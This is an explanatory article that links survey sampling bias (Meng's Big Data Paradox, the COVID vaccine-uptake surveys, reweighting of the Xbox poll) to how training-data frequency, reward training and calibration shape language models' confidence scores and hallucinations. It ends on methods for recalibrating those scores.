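The result of 80% is therefore compatible with almost any population. The population figure is 80% if $r = 1$, 50% if $r = 4$ and 31% if $r = 9$, and we can't tell which is right from the answers alone.

The margin of error doesn't show how far the result is from the truth. For a share of 80%, the usual formula is $1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / n}$, which comes to 2 points when the pollster interviews about 1,540 people. With 100 times as many interviews at the same festival, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points, but the result is still 30 points too high. The formula measures only how much the result would vary if the pollster repeated the survey in the same way.

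### How a tiny correlation ruins a huge sample

Selection can be much subtler than this and still do serious harm. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average, and the formula holds whether or not the sample is random.

Let $G$ be 1 for a person who prefers apples and 0 for anyone else, and let $R$ be 1 if the survey records that person's answer and 0 if it doesn't. Write $E$ for an average over the whole population. The average of $R$ is then $f$, the share of the population in the survey. The sample average is the sum of $G$ over the people with $R = 1$, divided by their number, or $E(RG)/f$. Its error is

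$$\frac{E(RG)}{f} - E(G) = \frac{E(RG) - E(R)\,E(G)}{f} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R, G)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation $\rho$ multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because $R$ is either 0 or 1. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$, the error becomes

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly a person's presence in the survey is related to their answer. The middle term depends only on the fraction of the population surveyed, and it falls to zero when the survey covers everyone. The last term is larger when people's answers differ more. The formula is pure algebra, so it needs no assumption about randomness, but it requires the recorded answers to be true.

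If the festival takes place in a town of a million people and the pollster interviews 1,540 of them, the middle term is 25.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. A correlation of just 0.024 then produces the whole 30-point error.

We can also ask how many randomly chosen people would do as well. A random sample of $m$ people has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Setting this equal to the error above gives the effective sample size:

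$$m = \frac{\sigma^2}{\text{error}^2} = \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}$$

For the festival, this is 0.25/0.09, or about three people. It would still be three if the pollster interviewed 154,000.

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He compared a large online survey with the result and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in the survey. He then imagined pooling all the polls from the final weeks, which might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. The error would be 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, and the effective sample size would be about 400.

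Few people would notice a bias of this size while collecting the data. In an evenly divided electorate, it arises if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answer. But the conventional margin of error for 2.3 million answers is 0.06 points, so the pooled poll would be wrong by about 40 times its margin. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes us surer of a wrong answer.

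A small poll with the same bias would mislead less. In a town of 10,000 voters, a 1% poll would reach 100 people. Its estimate would also be 2.5 points off on average, but its margin of error would be about 10 points, so few people would put much trust in the result.

Size does help once a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares a random survey of 1% of the population, in which 60% respond, with an administrative dataset that covers 80%. The administrative dataset is more accurate unless its correlation is more than 26 times as large as the survey's. If it covers only half the population, that threshold drops to 13 times.

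However, the correlation can change with the size of the sample. When the festival sample grows from 1,540 to 154,000 people and apple lovers remain four times as likely to take part, the correlation rises from 0.024 to 0.26. A value of $\rho$ measured in a small dataset therefore can't be assumed to hold in a larger one. For this comparison, the ratio of people's chances of selection is easier to interpret.

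A survey can't measure its own $\rho$, because everyone in the sample has $R = 1$ and the data contain nobody with $R = 0$ to compare them with. Meng could calculate $\rho$ for 2016 only because the election later revealed the true vote.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

COVID-19 vaccination in the United States provided another such test, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with that count:

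| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

The CDC's count was also imperfect, but if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error would still have been between 14 and 20 points. In April, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. The Axios–Ipsos confidence intervals were much wider than Facebook's and contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

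The surveys differed in whom they could reach. Facebook invited its active users. The Census Bureau started from a list of addresses but could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which it had a phone number or email address. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. A survey's sampling frame is the list from which it draws people, and collecting more responses doesn't reveal the opinions of people who aren't on that list.

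The Facebook survey was also poor at comparing states in March 2021, although a biased survey might still be useful for comparisons, just as a badly calibrated score can rank answers well. It put about 65% of pairs of states in the same order as the CDC's ranking, a rank correlation of 0.31. By May this had risen to about 89% of pairs, a correlation of 0.78. The survey's trends were unreliable as well, because its overestimate grew after January, when it was only a few points. Subtracting the January error from later results would still have left a large error in May.

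The advantage of Axios–Ipsos came from careful recruitment, not from its small size. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC's figure.

### How surveys recover

If pollsters know each person's chance of selection, they can correct for the bias so that their estimate is right on average. They weight each answer by one divided by that chance, a method known as Horvitz–Thompson weighting. The festival sample of 1,540 contains 1,232 apple lovers and 308 others. Apple lovers were four times as likely to take part, so each counts a quarter as much. Together they count as 308 people, the same as the others, so the weighted result is 50%.

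This works only if the chances are right. A pollster who believed apple lovers were three times as likely to take part would get 57%. Meng points out that nobody knows these chances for most large datasets, and that small errors in them can produce enormous weights for people who were very unlikely to take part.

A more practical method is to reweight the sample to match known facts about the population, such as its mix of ages. Pollsters divide the population into groups, or cells, estimate the answer in each cell, and average the estimates using each cell's true size $N_j$:

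$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\, \hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) tested this on an extreme case in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, using a poll of 345,858 Xbox users taken before the 2012 US election. The sample was 93% male and 65% aged 18 to 29, compared with 47% and 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won.

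They divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and previous vote, which gave 176,256 cells. That left about two respondents per cell on average, and many cells had almost none, so a regression model estimated each cell's vote partly from similar cells. The cell sizes came from 2008 exit polls, so the method didn't rely on the result it was trying to predict. The day before the election, the estimate was within 0.6 points of Barack Obama's actual share of the two-party vote.

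Reweighting assumes that, within each cell, the people who answer are like the people who don't. Suppose half the population lives in the country, where 90% prefer apples, and half in the city, where 10% do. If the festival sample shows 80% preferring apples only because it contains seven country people for every city person, reweighting by place gives the correct 50%. If instead apple lovers from both places are four times as likely to attend as everyone else, the raw sample again shows 80%, but 97% of its country people and 31% of its city people prefer apples. Reweighting then gives 64%, which is still 14 points too high.

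The vaccination surveys had the same problem. The Facebook survey weighted on age and gender but not on education or race, and even after weighting, people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Census survey did weight on education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. When Bradley and colleagues weighted the March Axios–Ipsos sample on the same variables as the Facebook survey, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook, so most of the difference between the two came from who had answered.

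An outside benchmark can correct errors that weights alone can't. From June 2021, the AP–NORC survey weighted its COVID-19 results to match the CDC's vaccination count. This makes the survey's vaccination figure correct by design, but the figure then adds nothing to the CDC's count. The weighting may still improve the answers to other questions if the people missing from the vaccination figure are also missing from those answers.

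### A language model as a survey of text

To apply the commenter's argument to a language model, we need a counterpart for each part of a survey:

| Part of a survey | Apple survey | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Everyone in the town | What people would answer to the users' questions |
| Sampling frame | People at the festival | Text that developers can obtain |
| Selection | Who attends and agrees to talk | What people write, and what developers collect and keep |
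| Weights | Counting some answers more than others | Repeating some sources more often in training |
| Result | 80% prefer apples | The probability of an answer |
| Outside benchmark | A full count of preferences | Users' questions with checked answers |

Linguists already think about collections of text this way. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) treats a training corpus as a sample of a variety of language, such as American English, and warns that collecting whatever text is convenient usually makes the sample less representative. Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposes calling these systems "corpus models" because they model a particular collection of text.

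There is also a formal counterpart to the festival. According to *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022), a model that trains on selected data learns the probability of an answer given both the question and the selection. If $S = 1$ marks the texts that end up in the training data, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid x, S{=}1) = P(y \mid x)\; \frac{P(S{=}1 \mid x, y)}{P(S{=}1 \mid x)}$$

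The fraction is the chance that a text with answer $y$ enters the training data, divided by the average chance for texts about question $x$. At the festival, it is 4/2.5 = 1.6 for apples, which raises 50% to 80%. Reporting bias has the same form, since it makes some answers less likely to be written down at all.

The formula also shows that some kinds of uneven sampling do no harm. The web probably contains far more text about geography than about tax law, so the model has fewer texts about tax law to learn from. But if right and wrong answers to a tax question have the same chance of entering the training data, the fraction is 1 and the sampling doesn't distort the model's probabilities for that question. So a user only needs to know whether the selection of training data favoured some answers to the question at hand.

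Even the full training data wouldn't settle that. The developers of OLMo3 and Apertus, two open models, have released all of theirs, so anyone can count how often an answer appears in it. But the data doesn't include texts that people never wrote or that the developers never collected. A pollster can't calculate $\rho$ from the sample for the same reason. A user would also have to know how the text came to be written and collected.

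A single number also could not describe the quality of the training data. Meng stresses that the same data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another, because $\rho$ depends on what one wants to estimate. A language model answers millions of different questions, and each has its own $\rho$.

### A share without a margin of error

The commenter's pollster reports the 80% and a margin of error of 2 points. A token probability corresponds to the 80%, but the interface returns no margin of error for it.

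Suppose eight out of ten texts on one question give the same answer, and 8,000 out of 10,000 do on another. A model that matches these frequencies gives the majority answer a probability of 0.8 in both cases. If the texts were random samples, a pollster would report a margin of error of about 25 percentage points for the first figure and 0.8 points for the second. A user who sees only the model's probability can't tell which case it came from.

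A probability of 0.8 can also mean that the question has more than one good answer. *Uncertainty without qualification*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a distribution over next tokens doesn't show whether the question is underdetermined or the model lacks information. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, a model might split its probability between Tbilisi and Atlanta because it can't tell whether the user means the country or the US state. The user should then clarify the question. If the model splits its probability between two dates for an obscure battle, the user should look the date up.

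To get something like a margin of error, we could train the same model on several samples of text and see how much its probabilities vary. That would be extremely expensive, but checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, give a rough idea. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints of OLMo3. In one test, the prompt contains simple sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the arithmetic.

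On this test, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, never after 2.19 trillion, and 82% of the time after 2.21 trillion. Each checkpoint was trained on only about 1% more text than the one before, drawn at random from the same mix. Wen and colleagues judged the answers by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong options, so these swings in accuracy came from changes in the token probabilities. A user with only the middle checkpoint would have had no sign that accuracy was so different just before and after it.

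These prompts are deliberately misleading, and accuracy on ten common datasets remained stable throughout. The result suggests that the margin can be very large for some questions, though not that every token probability has a margin of 80 points. It also suggests that more training text doesn't reliably shrink the margin the way more interviews would in a survey.

### Counting votes and working things out

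The apple survey only counts answers, whereas a language model can answer questions that nobody has asked before. This is a serious objection to the analogy. A model that has learned arithmetic can work out 68 − 60 correctly even when its training text contains a biased sample of arithmetic problems, and it doesn't matter much how many people have written about that particular one.

Some of what looks like reasoning in a language model may only reflect how often each answer appears in its training texts. Suppose half of the texts give the right answer and the rest are split evenly between two wrong ones. A model that merely matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right answer and 0.25 to each wrong one. Its most probable answer is therefore right, helped by the split between the wrong answers.

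Krestnikov found that this can mislead researchers. Very small models trained on text with a single false rule preferred the correct solution to the false one in 47% of pairs. With two false rules that together appeared just as often, the figure rose to 79%. The correct solution's share of the probability was 48% in both cases, so the increase didn't reflect a stronger preference for truth. It occurred because the two wrong solutions split the rest of the probability.

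In other experiments, models inferred something from their training data but still got the probability wrong. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models learned about biased coins from scattered examples. For a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, every model gave that side a probability above 0.9. A pollster who averaged the same examples would have come closer. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a base model would make errors even if its training text contained none, so even a perfect sample isn't enough.

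A model can also infer the wrong rule from examples. Wen and colleagues gave models examples of obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then tested them on claims like "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which sounds false but is true. A model should do well on this test if it has learned to recognise truth and fail if it has learned what sounds true. During training, models switched back and forth between these two rules.

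Survey statisticians also generalise beyond the responses they count. Wang and colleagues had two respondents per cell, so they had to estimate most of their cells from similar people elsewhere. Their regression worked because they had chosen variables that predict how people vote, and they could confirm this against the election result. A language model generalises far more flexibly, and nobody chose its variables. Its ability to generalise weakens the commenter's claim that the sample decides everything, but it is also another reason to want a benchmark.

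### When the pollster gets paid for guessing right

Reward training changes the number in a way that no honest survey does. As with the biased coin, a pollster who gets paid for each correct guess does best to say "apples" every time, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer them. Someone who hears only the guesses can't work out what share of people prefer apples, even if they know exactly how the pollster chose the sample.

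This goes further than the commenter did. For a base model, knowing the training text well would help us interpret a probability of 0.8. After reward training, we would also need to know what the developer rewarded and how far the training went. If the rewards come from people's preferences, the people who compared the responses are a second sample to account for.

In practice, post-training leaves some information intact, and the post-trained model in Cruz and colleagues' census test still ranked people well. But its probabilities no longer represented proportions of any population, so a correction designed for a biased sample would not have been appropriate.

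### Opinion and truth

The apple survey measures what people prefer, so a perfect count of their preferences is the right answer. Language models come closest to this situation when researchers use them to simulate public opinion. According to *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025), the models do this well when people discuss the issue widely online and the prompt gives enough context. Researchers can check these simulations against real surveys.

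Most users want to know whether an answer is true. Take a group of questions on which the model gives its answer a probability of $q$. Let $t$ be the share of the relevant training text that agrees with the answer, $p$ the share of all people who would agree, and $a$ the share of these answers that are correct. The calibration error is then

$$q - a = (q - t) + (t - p) + (p - a)$$

Meng's formula covers only $t - p$, the error from sampling. The gap between $q$ and $t$ comes from generalisation and reward training, and the gap between $p$ and $a$ comes from people being wrong. Even if the training data contained everyone's opinion, so that $t = p$, the other two gaps would remain.

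Sampling bias can also help, because the gaps can cancel each other out. Suppose half of all people know that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and that they are four times as likely to write about it as people who believe the opposite, since many of them are astronomers or teachers. The true claim then makes up 80% of the text. This is a poor survey of opinion, but 80% is closer to the truth than 50%. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* argues that a corpus that represents dialects better can reduce stereotyping and poor service for some groups of speakers, but for facts, a sample biased towards people who know the answer is more useful.

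So knowing how developers collected the training text isn't enough to interpret a confidence score. It isn't strictly necessary either, because only $q$ and $a$ matter to the user, and a developer can measure both by checking a sample of the model's answers. The target population is now the set of questions that users ask. Developers often have a record of these questions, though not of everyone who writes on the web, so they can choose some at random. Checking about 1,540 answers with scores near 0.8 would give the accuracy of such answers to within 2 points.

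The festival's sampling problem can recur at this stage if the developer relies on feedback buttons instead. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers with a score of 0.8 are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. If users rate 5% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the developer receives 40 ratings of each kind and calculates an accuracy of 50%. Collecting ratings from a million more answers would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate near 50%.

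## How often a fact appears in training text, and what that does to confidence

A few developers publish their training text, so researchers can count how often a fact appears in it and compare the count with the model's accuracy and confidence. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model whose probabilities match its training text must make false statements at a rate close to the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in that text.

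### Why facts that appear once matter

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions in which the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, the documents are independent random draws from one source, and false statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones.

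The proof relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose we have $n$ documents and want to know how often a new document will state a fact that none of them contains. Set one of the $n$ documents aside at random. Its fact is missing from the others only if it appears exactly once in the whole collection, so the chance of this is

$$\widehat{MF} = \frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{n}$$

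A new document is in almost the same position as the one we set aside, so $\widehat{MF}$ also estimates how often new text will contain an unseen fact.

A model that matches the frequencies of new text has to devote about this share of its output to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all the candidates are false. The rate of false statements is therefore at least the share of once-seen facts, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections:

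$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, $e^{-s}$ is the ratio of true to false statements, and the inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. To compute $\text{Mis}(g,p)$, we group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities and compare those probabilities with the group's average frequency in real text, regardless of whether the statements are true.

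A model could avoid all errors by repeating only its training text. But it would then be miscalibrated by about $\widehat{MF}$, because it would never produce the new facts that new documents contain. With that much miscalibration, the inequality allows an error rate of zero.

### A case with birthdays

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday. 80 million are about a million famous people, and 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once. The share of once-seen facts is 20%, because the formula divides by the number of statements. Dividing by the number of people would wrongly give 95%.

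The 2023 inequality is no help here. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so for 99% certainty the third term is 3/(364 × 0.01), or 0.82, which wipes out the 20%. The extended theorem in *Why language models hallucinate* works better for birthdays. It also allows for questions and for the reply "I don't know":

$$\text{error rate} \ge r - \text{mis} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln n + 35}{\sqrt{n}}$$

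In this version, $r$ is the share of once-seen facts, $\text{mis}$ is a simpler measure of miscalibration, $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $n$ is the number of training examples. With our numbers, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, or 18%. A companion result shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20%, so the bound is tight.

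The proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false, where half are true and half are random falsehoods. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. In our example, about 20% of the true statements concern people absent from the training text. If the model rejects all of these, it misclassifies 10% of all the statements. The proof shows that any calibrated model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when classifying statements, which again gives 20%.

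The number of birthdays the model has seen exactly once matters because it indicates how many birthdays the model has never seen. The theorem doesn't imply that the model gets the once-seen birthdays wrong, and the model may remember all of them.

The 20% figure applies if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If they ask mostly about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

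### Calibrated and still false

When asked for the birthday of a person who never appears in the training text, an ideal base model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Any date it picks is almost certainly wrong, but its score is calibrated because dates scored at 0.3% are right about 0.3% of the time. A model calibrated to its training text can therefore still make false statements, although it can give them suitably low scores.

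Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between them would have given a low semantic confidence, which is reassuring for anyone who looks at the score. But most users see only the date, and any single reply looks like a fact.

The theorem doesn't make false statements inevitable for assistants. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" need never be wrong. But it would be badly calibrated to ordinary text, because people who mention a birthday usually state the date. This is the sense in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models trained to avoid falsehoods "should be poorly calibrated". Such an assistant could still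 have a well-calibrated confidence score. For example, it could decline to guess unknown birthdays and be right on 95% of the answers it scores at 0.95.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on models small enough to control. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often the statements repeated. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase is smaller than the theorem's first term alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it.

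### Counting in open training text

Many things appear only rarely in real text. *LMEnt* (2025) provides hyperlink counts for entities (people, places and other named things) in a training corpus of 3.6 billion tokens based on Wikipedia. About 4.3 million entities have at least one link pointing to them, and 23% of these have exactly one. Those single links are less than 1% of all 115 million links. The share is probably higher for facts, because even text about a famous person contains details that appear nowhere else.

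Two 2023 studies, one by Kandpal and colleagues and one by Mallen and colleagues, found that language models answered more accurately when the relevant knowledge was common in text. The pattern persists in newer models. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports results for nanochat, a small model with open training data, on two sets of factual questions. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer was frequent in its training text as when it was rare. The effect was weaker when the model could read a relevant passage before answering, especially on one of the two sets.

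*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures how often a fact appears by counting sentences that mention both entities in it. Counting the answer alone would include too much, since "Warsaw" appears in many sentences that have nothing to do with Marie Curie. Counting both entities is still approximate, because a sentence about Curie leaving Warsaw would count towards the fact that she was born there.

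A model's judgements of how popular entities are follow their counts in the training text closely overall, but much less closely among rare entities. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 entities appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text behind OLMo 3, then asked the models to compare the entities' popularity. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between judgements and counts was 0.80 on average, but 0.31 among the 200 rarest entities of each type. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow real-world popularity. However, the correlation they report for Wikipedia page views (0.76) is between page views and counts in the training text, so it doesn't directly test how well the judgements match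 page views.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

When a model doesn't know someone's birthday, no wrong date stands out, so a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates. On other questions, one wrong answer may be far more familiar than the right one. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, on who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They had no access to the training data, so they measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it.

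When GPT-3.5 was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one in about 40–70% of cases, depending on the topic. The effect was clearest for birthplaces. The typical wrong city had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true birthplace, and the model repeatedly named the same few cities. But models don't always replace an unknown name with a famous one. For films, the typical wrong director had pages in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the right one.

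Ni and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability of its answer's tokens. For films and songs, confidence also tended to be higher when more Wikipedia articles mentioned both the subject of the question and the model's answer. Among GPT-3.5's wrong answers, the correlation between this article count and confidence, after adjusting for popularity, was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. For the other five models, it was between 0.14 and 0.46 on these topics, and larger versions of Qwen2.5 did not have lower correlations. For birthplaces, the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and a city.

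When Ni and colleagues added popularity information to the confidence score, the average score of wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.25. This suggests that frequency counts can help identify confident errors, even when the counts come from Wikipedia rather than the model's own training text.

Associations can be misleading even if every statement in the training text is true. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 imaginary people and controlled how strongly a surname predicted details such as a birthplace. As the link became stronger, perplexity and other common methods became worse at detecting false answers.

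Suppose 90% of people with a certain surname come from one city. A model that knows nothing else about a person with that surname should give the city a probability of 0.9. If the pattern holds for new people, the score is calibrated. But the 10% of answers that are wrong have the same score as the 90% that are right, so the score cannot discriminate between right and wrong answers within this group.

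Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often the entities in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Stated confidence and agreement between ten sampled answers both rose with this overlap. Some of that rise is justified, since Darwin and *The Origin of Species* appear together because he wrote it. But for the two smaller models, most methods for detecting errors, including perplexity, were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap.

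*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that larger countries tend to be mentioned more often in OLMo 2's training text, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model can therefore often guess which of two countries is larger by picking the more familiar name. This shortcut would fail for France and Kazakhstan, because France is the more familiar name but Kazakhstan is more than four times as large.

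*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, errors based on strong associations occurred mainly with popular subjects, so an app can't catch them simply by flagging answers about obscure subjects. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) that models can also give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge.

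### What outsiders can look up

Anyone can search the training text of a few open models. For Pythia and OLMo 2, a public index called infini-gram counts exact matches for a phrase in about thirty milliseconds. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that this count is only a minimum. The search misses copies that differ by even a curly quotation mark or a line break, and the OLMo 2 index leaves out the separate mix of text that developers used in the last stage of pretraining.

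Searches for two names together have further limits. According to *Counting Clues* (2025), Infini-gram only finds pairs within a span of at most 1,000 tokens, so it may miss a fact spread across a long document. It also estimates the number of joint appearances when either name is very common (more than 500,000 occurrences).

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's reply and the model's full training data, including post-training data, within seconds. This helps a user see where a phrase may have come from. A match doesn't show that the phrase is true, and a correct answer in new words may have no match.

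Mozafari and colleagues tested only OLMo models because other developers usually don't publish their training data. Even with the data available, they needed sixteen large machines running for seven days and about 100 terabytes of storage to build a searchable index.

Developers can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) classes the training data of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, whose weights anyone can download, as undisclosed, along with that of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat. For these models, it counts entities in OLMo 2's corpus instead, on the grounds that large collections of web text overlap substantially. This seems reasonable for common facts but is much less reliable for rare ones, because one developer may have kept the only page that states a fact while another discarded it.

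### Filters, duplicates and repeated sources

Developers also change how often a fact appears in the training text. They filter out pages they consider poor, remove duplicates and can show a model some sources several times. These choices give some sources more weight than others, but outsiders rarely know what the choices are.

If fifty news sites carry the same obituary and the developer keeps one copy, a birthday that appeared fifty times now appears once. In the earlier example, removing three quarters of the statements about famous people would leave 20 million about them and 20 million about everyone else. Facts that appear only once would rise from 20% to 50% of the statements, even though the text would still include just as many people's birthdays. The theorem would no longer strictly apply, because text without duplicates isn't a set of independent random draws. But a model that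 matched the new text would write about obscure people more often, so it would probably make more false statements.

Repeating training examples can reduce false statements but make calibration worse. Miao and Kearns trained a small T5 model on 10,000 biographies, about 28% of which appeared once. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, the rate of false statements fell by about 40%, and the model's accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. Calibration became worse because the model assigned the repeated examples more probability than they had in the original distribution.

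In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current assistants, repetition late in training increased the rate of false statements, while repetition early in training reduced it by 8–10%. An outsider would therefore need to know when the repeated text appeared in training, as well as how often.

### Answers that are not in the text

How often a fact appears in training text matters much less when a model can work out the answer, as with 68 − 60. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts from their theorem. When Kalai and his co-authors asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. The researchers attribute the difference to the models rather than to their training text, which was probably similar.

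Models can also get frequent facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to published articles usually appear in many places, so their theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. *HALoGEN* (2025), which traces false statements back to training text, has a separate category for errors where the correct fact was present.

The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for a model to discover anything. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace this assumption with a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If $\gamma$ is the average probability that a candidate the model proposes from this frontier is true, then

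$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{falsehoods}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the model would make one discovery for every four false proposals.

Researchers trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models recovered some of these answers exactly, and recovered more when a larger share of the training facts appeared only once. A larger share of such facts also predicts more false statements about birthdays.

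Uzunoglu and colleagues also note that leading models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The counterexample could not have appeared in the training text before anyone found it, but mathematicians can check it by calculation. If a stranger's birthday never appears in the training text, that is a good reason to distrust the model's answer, because the model had nothing to work it out from.

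## Recalibration with labelled questions, and what happens when the questions change

A developer can turn a badly calibrated score into a usable percentage by checking how often answers with that score are right. For example, the developer of an app that answers customers' questions about a bank's products could draw a random sample of the questions customers have asked and run the model on them with the app's prompt and settings. Someone who knows the products then marks each answer right or wrong. The developer uses some of these labelled answers to fit a correction, a rule that turns each raw score into a new one, and tests it on the rest. The test needs separate answers because a correction can pick up chance patterns in the answers used to fit it.

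Mistakes in the marking distort the result. If the markers label 5% of right answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as right, a group of answers that is 90% correct looks 86% correct. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) suggests using a more capable language model as the marker when nobody has time to mark answers, but warns that its judgements may differ from people's.

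### Three ways to correct a score

Temperature scaling changes a score through its odds, $s/(1-s)$. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number $T$ and converts the result back into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

With $T = 2$, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 3, so the corrected score is 0.75. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled answers. Guo and colleagues found this method the simplest of those they tried on neural networks and often the most effective. But in this form it can't lower a score from above 0.5 to 0.5 or below, so it can't correct a score of 0.9 on answers that are right 40% of the time. Developers with access to all the logits can divide those by $T$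 instead, which spreads the probability over every token in the vocabulary and removes this limit.

Platt scaling adds a second number, which raises or lowers all the scores together:

$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.38.

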